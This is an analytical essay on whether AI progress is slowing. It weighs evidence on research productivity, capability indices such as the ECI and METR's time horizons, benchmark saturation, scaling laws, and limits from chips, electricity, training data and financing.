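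Other evidence points to a general decline in research productivity, with exceptions. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an overview by the economist Matt Clancy, describes similar findings for firms in Germany and China. Results for Japanese industries were mixed, and research productivity rose in German information services. Clancy considers the objection that researchers now pursue goals other than higher yields or denser chips. This would explain the figures for corn only if the share of research aimed at yields had fallen by 83% to 95%, which he finds hard to believe.

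There is good evidence that research productivity declines within particular technologies, though the size of the decline is uncertain. It is much less clear whether new technologies make up for it. Engineers a century ago could have measured falling research productivity in mechanical calculators without learning anything about transistors. Total factor productivity covers the whole economy, but it is too unreliable to settle the question.

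### When effort stops growing

Exponential growth and falling research productivity are compatible as long as effort rises fast enough to make up the difference. Bloom and colleagues describe this with a model in which ideas get harder to find as a technology improves:

growth rate = constant × S ÷ A^β

Here S is research effort, A is the level the technology has reached, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the technology to grow steadily, effort has to grow β times as fast as the technology does. Chips have a β of about 0.2, so 35% growth a year requires effort to grow 7% a year. If effort grew at half that rate, chip growth would eventually settle at 17.5% a year, a doubling every four years.

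By this measure, chip research has been unusually easy. Each doubling of the transistor count reduced research productivity by only 13%. In the economy as a whole, where β is about 3.4, each doubling of productivity reduces research productivity by about 90%. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because the industry went through so many doublings.

If the chip industry had held its research effort constant, the model implies that transistor counts would have grown about 14-fold over the next ten years instead of 32-fold, and nearly 80-fold over twenty years instead of about 1,000-fold. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to 3.4 after ten years and 4.8 after twenty. Progress would slow steadily without reaching a limit, and the slowdown would be hard to see in the data for the first few years.

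Research effort cannot outgrow the economy forever. In the US, it grew by 4.3% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s, much faster than the population. Nintil thinks research spending is very unlikely to take up a large part of national income soon, so there is room for more growth. Machines that do research could also provide the extra effort, which would make a shortage of people matter less.

### The complexity brake

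In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay arguing that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks their argument into steps, roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware.
2. People could get that software only by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
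3. They will not understand the brain well enough by 2045. Neuroscience advances irregularly, and each discovery shows that the next level is more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.
4. They will not duplicate a brain by 2045 either, because even a good scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave.
5. They will not create an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because AI research is far from doing so, is not improving exponentially, and is subject to the same brake.

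The conclusion follows if all five steps are true. But AI Impacts pointed out that the essay gave little evidence for its claims about the speed of research, and that other experts disagreed with those claims.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and cited only his 2001 essay. He argued that software had improved as well as hardware. On one standard planning problem, better algorithms had made programs 43,000 times faster in fifteen years, while better processors had made them 1,000 times faster. IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had got its knowledge by reading ordinary documents.

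Kurzweil answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design must be fairly simple, since the genome contains so little information. He estimated about 50 million bytes after compression, roughly half of it for the brain, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. The genome's size limits how long the design can be, but we can infer little from it about how long people will take to find that design, because even a short program can be very hard to discover.

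The last step failed. Developers built language models from scratch, and still only partly understand how the models work. Allen and Greaves may still be right that neuroscience gets harder as it advances, but AI turned out not to depend on it. Kurzweil was right that software could improve without waiting for a full theory, though it did not improve through the brain scanning he favoured.

But inputs also grew enormously. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. Moore's law alone would have multiplied it by 1.4 a year, so most of the growth came from more specialised chips, larger numbers of them and longer training. Research effort also grew quickly. Clancy describes a 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu that compared the number of people publishing on machine learning with progress on standard tests. Effort in computer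 vision had risen about tenfold, but progress had not become visibly faster. AI therefore avoided the slowdown that Allen and Greaves described, but with rapidly growing inputs, as the chip industry had.

### S-curves and experience curves

Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one nears the top of its S-curve. Computer chips show that whether progress continues can depend on what people measure. Processor clock speeds rose quickly until about 2004 and then levelled off, mainly because faster chips got too hot. Transistor counts kept rising. Apple's M1 Ultra had 114 billion in 2022, compared with 3,500 on an Intel chip from 1972, a doubling every two years for half a century. But Apple reached that number by joining two chips together, so engineers kept the best-known trend going by changing what they counted as a chip.

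An experience curve relates the cost of a product to how much of it people have made. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, published the first well-known example in 1936. He found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is the general rule that cost falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. At 20% per doubling, ten doublings reduce the cost by almost 90%.

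In the general form of Moore's law, cost depends on time, while in Wright's law it depends on total production to date. If production grows exponentially, both laws predict exponentially falling costs, so it is hard to tell from past data which is right. Their predictions differ when production stops growing. A factory that makes the same number of units each year takes longer and longer to double its total, so under Wright's law its costs fall more and more slowly. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because lower costs lead people to buy more.

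In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several such rules on 62 technologies, fitting each rule to the early data and using it to forecast the later data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well. In 2016 J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied 53 technologies and found that a simple model with a steady trend and random shocks gave a good estimate of how large the forecast errors would be. Exponential improvement is thus fairly common, and Kurzweil was right that it isn't confined to chips.

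The rates vary greatly, though. Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee compared 28 technologies in 2015 and found that they improved at rates from about 3% a year for electric motors to about 65% for optical communications. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, while the price of coal has shown no clear trend for more than a century. In 2021 Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee used patents to estimate how fast 1,757 technologies were improving, and put more than 80% of them below 25% a year. A trend from computing is therefore a poor guide to medicine, building or transport. Even these studies may overstate the pace of improvement, because people seldom keep long records of technologies that failed.

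### Cheaper computing and economic growth

Economic growth need not accelerate even if computing gets cheaper forever, as John Quiggin has argued against the idea of a singularity. Suppose computing takes 4% of all spending and its price falls by 30% a year. If people buy enough additional computing to keep its share of spending at 4%, the falling price makes a large but constant contribution of about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth.

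If people want only a fixed amount of computing, the benefit is much smaller. Once computing is free, they have saved the 4% and have nothing more to gain. Most other spending goes on things like housing, food and care, which become more important to growth as computing gets cheaper.

Growth will speed up only if computing takes over more of the economy, either by doing work that people now do or by making other things cheaper to produce. AI might make that possible, but the falling price of calculation does not prove that it will.

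### Disruption and narrowing attention

Researchers have also looked for signs of slowing in the papers themselves. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since 1945. They call a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the older work it built on. The average disruptiveness score fell by more than 90%, though the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

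Vincent Holst and colleagues showed in 2024 that some papers appeared in the databases with no references, which gave them the highest possible score. Such records were more common for older papers, and removing them eliminated most of the decline. Longer reference lists in newer papers also lower the score. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remained after they corrected for these effects. The dispute makes the falling score weak evidence that science is slowing, particularly as the score measures citation habits rather than what people learned.

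In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (October 2026) looked specifically at computer science. They took 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025, extracted ten keywords from each abstract, and measured how unequally the keywords were distributed. A score of 0 means that all keywords are equally common, and a score near 1 means that a few account for almost everything. The score stayed nearly flat until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33, while AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55%.

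They also followed researchers who changed fields, and found that 54% of the moves ended in AI. That is only slightly above the 50% we would see if every move began or ended in AI and equal numbers entered and left. Peer review shows a clearer sign of strain. Across 73,089 reviews, reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

Lu and colleagues studied what happens after a breakthrough by treating each noun in regular use as an idea. The number of active ideas followed an S-curve after the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 and again after the Transformer. Each time, the number reached a higher ceiling than before and then dropped below it, and the second drop was larger. The researchers argue that a successful method attracts so many people that it uses up the variety from which the next method would come.

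They acknowledge that they have too few years of data since 2022 to be sure of the latest cycle, and that their citation data are thin before 2012. Their simulation, in which the range of accepted papers narrowed when prolific authors did more of the reviewing, is only an illustration. Nouns are also a crude measure of ideas, since researchers can rename an old idea or use an old word for a new one.

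The sudden break in 2017 is also in doubt. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers and found that computer-science papers had been growing more alike at an almost constant rate since long before 2022, with a slight slowdown since 2021. Both studies find that the field is narrowing, but the steady trend suggests that the narrowing began before the Transformer appeared.

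A narrower focus in AI research need not slow progress soon. Many people working on one successful method can improve it quickly, and language models became far more capable during the years when attention was most concentrated. Progress could slow later if that method reaches its limits and few people have been working on alternatives. Further progress would then depend on a new insight, which more money and computing power would not guarantee.

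## Measured trends in AI capability

AI capability has risen faster since 2024 than it did before on two public measures that cover enough years to compare, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons. If AI research were already running short of ideas, each new generation of models should beat the last by a smaller margin.

### What an ECI point means

By spring 2026 the ECI combined 37 benchmarks, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI looks for the set of model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduces all the known scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a formula of this type, for a smaller index of mathematics tests:

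chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. The effect of one point on a test score depends on the model's starting score. If a point raises the odds of a correct answer by 10%, a model scoring 50% rises to 52.4%, but a model scoring 95% rises only to 95.4%.

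Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Going from 150 to 151 on the ECI may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 130 to 131, so a straight line on the index doesn't prove that underlying capability is growing steadily. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon.

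On Epoch's scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch dates the change of pace to about April 2024, and in September 2026 it put the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress on the index therefore sped up once and has kept roughly the same pace since. The outside estimates Todd cites put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, close to the existing trend, although many people took it as a sign of a new acceleration. However, progress on Anthropic's internal version of the index later sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate, according to Naam's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

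### Testing for acceleration

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether the apparent speed-up was real, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and results from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbolic curve. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This method penalizes curves that match past data but forecast badly.

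For three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, an automatic checker grades the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

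A switch to a steeper straight line is a single increase in speed, whereas in Good's intelligence explosion the line would keep bending upwards. Epoch AI can't rule that out, because several upward-bending curves forecast almost as well. The result also depends partly on hindsight, since few people in early 2024 would have thought to draw a separate line for reasoning models. Six of the eight curves are either straight or bend upwards, so the study was better at telling steady progress from faster progress than at finding a slowdown.

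WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. But the WeirdML result may mean that the speed-up is narrower than it looks. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

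Scores that OpenAI has published fit this explanation. They measure how well a model predicts text before later training on problems or human ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. Someone who followed only this measure would have thought OpenAI's progress had stalled while the ECI and METR's horizons were rising faster than ever. The scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3. Some of the apparent stall may be an artefact, since OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test the models on.

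### How METR estimates time horizons

Researchers at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to measure models that could barely write a paragraph and models that could write complex programs on one scale. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, they did this by combining tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds with tasks that can take an expert eight hours.

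METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an expert estimate for some tasks without reliable times. METR then runs an AI model six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. It fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, and reads the horizon off the curve.

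A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the model on a task it had failed would therefore often produce another failure.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists most of the main values:

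| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on the period and the set of tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced its original tasks with a larger set, called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026).

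| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 89-day doubling time is probably too short. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute for the 80% horizon, are closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year. The ECI also implies a doubling every four months, since it rises 15 points a year and five points correspond to one doubling.

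### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and according to Todd, the longest task in the later set takes 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not say much about the upper limit of the model's horizon. It estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

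The choice of tasks also matters at shorter lengths. When METR switched to the larger set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A fairly small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. The leading models' horizons passed through this range between 2023 and late 2024, which must have made progress in those years look faster than it was.

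The easy stretch can't explain the growth from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which is about four doublings in 14 months, or one every three and a half months. Even if the true value for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, the bottom of its range, the doubling time is under five months, compared with seven in the original trend.

Some forecasters expect horizons to begin growing faster than exponentially. According to Todd, they reason that a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. One of his readers replied that a junior programmer who can build a feature in a few weeks still can't lead a project that lasts years. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

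### Full benchmarks and new ones

Claims of a slowdown often rely on benchmarks where models have little left to gain. One example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reports that models gained 16.1 percentage points on MMLU in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He concludes that the returns on research are diminishing.

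But a model improving at a constant pace would produce much the same figures. Suppose it starts at 50% and its odds of a correct answer double every year. Its score rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%, so the yearly gain falls from 16.7 points to 2.9. GPT-4 had already reached about 86% on MMLU in 2023, so no later model could have gained 16 points.

El Louadi also presents a smooth line of falling prediction error from 2012 to 2025 as evidence that AI has never suddenly accelerated. He calculated the line from the growth of compute, using a standard formula that relates compute to error, so it would have been smooth however actual models performed.

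Scores on newer tests have risen sharply. ARC-AGI-3 asks a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, and people can solve all of them. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% among leading models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% when it ran with software that included OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context, so some of the difficulty lay outside the model. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared that tier saturated.

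These rises exaggerate the pace of progress, while MMLU understates it, because a small gain in ability changes a score most in the middle of the range. Test designers choose problems that current models can't solve, so scores on a new test start near zero and then pass quickly through the middle.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how many of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell apart and near the highest that seems achievable. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the first and fifth models by the statistical uncertainty in that gap, and converted the result to an index from 0 to 1. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though the trend with age wasn't statistically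 significant. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had secret questions.

The total of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the uncertainty. They treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, so that a few huge tests wouldn't dominate the results. With leading scores of 92% and 90%, such a test gets an index of 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. If all 10,000 questions count, the index is practically zero. Other settings hardly changed the ranking of the benchmarks but moved most of them to a different category. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so a benchmark with five models stuck together at 40% would look saturated too. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and it may mean that the models have reached a real limit or that the test is faulty. OpenAI found such faults in SWE-bench Verified,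 a popular programming benchmark whose automatic tests rejected many correct solutions.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14 hours before METR's correction, and an 80% horizon of about one hour. The difference is so large because METR's fitted curve falls slowly as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.53. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model's 95% horizon would be about three minutes.

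METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. With a 14-fold gap and a doubling every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 15 months after the 50% horizon does. The gap is therefore a delay and doesn't indicate that progress is slowing. Todd had estimated that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would be about six hours, which he said would be six months of progress in two months. The chart Naam reproduces shows four hours. That is still a large rise from one hour, but one model's estimate is too noisy to establish a new trend.

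In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability, the main weakness of these systems. He points out that nobody has measured the trend at 95% or 99%. METR expects it to be similar, but testing this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. How much the objection matters depends on the work. A programmer who can test code in seconds may get a lot of use from a model that fails half the time, but a hospital can't use such a model to choose drug doses.

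### Work without an automatic check

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists. A computer scores every task, no other people or AI systems are involved, resources are rarely limited, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. The people METR timed were also new to the material, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours, but someone who knew the project might finish much sooner.

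Models do worse when people judge their work as a whole. In a study that METR summarises in its *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI is about 16 minutes, though OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success on longer tasks is rising. METR has found exponential trends in several other fields, but at very different levels, so a horizon measured on software is a poor guide to how long a task a model could handle elsewhere.

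METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

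These judgement tasks measure capability at only one date, and measuring the pace of progress takes several years of comparable results. Such results exist for well-specified tasks, and they show no sign of a slowdown up to November 2026. Progress on work that depends on judgement could be nearly as fast from a lower starting point, or much slower, and the public measurements aren't yet enough to determine which.

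## Chips, electricity, data, money and deliberate pauses

AI has become more capable partly because developers have used several times more compute each year. No input can grow that fast forever, so progress may slow when developers run short of chips, electricity, text or money, even if researchers still have ideas. In 2026 some developers also began to hold back on purpose.

### Scaling laws

More and better training data, more compute, and more efficient algorithms can all improve a language model. Researchers often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If a company doubles its compute and finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

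A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from the resources that went into it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best known:

error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and D is how many tokens (words or pieces of words) are in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain even with unlimited resources, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, and developers get the lowest error from a given number of calculations by using roughly 20 tokens for each adjustable number.

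Because the exponents are small, improvement takes large increases in compute. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable error, so halving that error takes roughly 90 times the compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a similar rule for time horizons, in which a developer needs 4.6 times the effective compute to double a model's horizon. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency, or both.

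### What fivefold growth requires

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 500 trillion trillion calculations. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much calculation each year, as it would under Moore's law, a developer has to spend about 3.6 times as much each year to get five times the compute.

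| Years later | Compute, compared with the start | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.3 billion |
| 1 | 5 | $1.1 billion |
| 2 | 25 | $3.8 billion |
| 3 | 125 | $14 billion |
| 4 | 625 | $49 billion |
| 5 | 3,125 | $174 billion |
| 10 | about 10 million | about $100 trillion |

After ten years, a single run would cost nearly as much as the world produces in a year. The starting price is an assumption, but a price ten times lower would delay this by less than two years. Fivefold growth will therefore end, though people disagree about when.

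Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined which of four constraints would limit training runs first: electricity, chip manufacturing, data or latency (the unavoidable delays as signals pass through a large model, which restrict how much calculation fits into one run). It concluded that runs 400 times the size of Grok 4's would probably be feasible by 2030. At fivefold annual growth, developers would reach that size in early 2029. If they can manage little more than that by mid-2030, growth from Grok 4 onwards will average about 3.3-fold a year.

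Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again found that the main trends could continue to the end of the decade. It named a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

### Chips and memory

According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may be due to buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

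Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while the leading developers take a growing share of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they used 25%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, they would need 40% in 2026, 64% in 2027 and more than all of it in 2028. They will reach a limit sooner if Google, Meta and everyone else keep a large part of the supply. After that, developers could still move chips from serving customers to training, but they would lose revenue.

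Demand for chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips, running a large open model, could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens of text a second at the end of 2025. The figure depends mainly on how much text the model has to read first. Worldwide demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. The demand figures are rough, though, and higher prices would push some users towards smaller models.

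When a model writes an answer, memory is often a tighter constraint than arithmetic. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's numbers and stored information about the earlier text from memory again, and some of their arithmetic capacity may sit idle while they wait. Total memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, has been growing about 4.1-fold a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that capacity for agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. That was faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity, but well short of tenfold.

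Ordinary computer memory has become scarce too. The programmer Martin Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type rose from $110 in May 2025 to $415 that December. He expects shortages to last until new factories open in 2028.

### Electricity and construction

A large AI data centre uses about as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI lists one in New Carlisle, Indiana, with a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a cost of $35 billion. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

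*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that, if the trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's researchers thought companies could probably get the chips and the money, but were less sure about the power. In a separate study with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Developers might get around a weak local grid by spreading one run across several sites, but engineers have so far done this only on a smaller scale.

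Construction plans already show a lull in the growth of the largest AI data centres. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee until the second half of 2027, when it expected two new sites to bring the largest site's capacity back to its trend of 3.3-fold growth a year. The capacities Epoch lists for Colossus 2 in July 2026 and Meta's Hyperion in January 2028 imply growth of only about 2.2-fold a year. New sites open irregularly, so this slower growth may mean little, but Epoch also thinks projects are more likely to run late than early.

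Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
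| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they might find that nobody wants the result. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. If each step takes longer to build, they wait longer to see what it earns. Epoch estimated that every tenfold increase adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain, and Epoch's article uses eight months instead of a year when discussing how its analysis might be wrong.

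Later evidence makes the delay look somewhat smaller. In November 2025 Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, the bottom of its earlier range. A year later it estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold in the article on lead times, though the two figures may cover different periods. The argument remains untested for the longest delays, those for new chip factories, because no single developer has yet made investments that large.

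### Human-written text

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

Hoffmann's formula gives a similar date. At 20 tokens for each adjustable number, a run the size of Grok 4's needs about 40 trillion tokens. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so five times the compute needs only 2.2 times the text. If compute grows fivefold a year from mid-2025, the largest run would need all 300 trillion tokens around the start of 2028. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can train on the same text about four times and benefit nearly as much as from new text. That would postpone the shortage to late 2029.

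These dates are probably too early, because they are based on the assumption that developers use all their training compute for predicting text. Developers now use a good deal of it for reinforcement learning instead.

### The revenue that spending requires

The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch expected five of them together to spend more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. US investment in computing infrastructure had already doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of the economy.

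Between July and September 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years of growth at that rate would take it to about $2.6 trillion a year, roughly the size of the Italian economy. It is hard to see how any company could pay that much by 2029, so growth in spending will almost certainly slow before then.

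Borrowing can postpone the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. About $35 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips. A company set up for this deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the riskiest debt, which Broadcom doesn't protect. The other $15 billion is for data centres, and Google has promised to cover some of the rent if it isn't paid.

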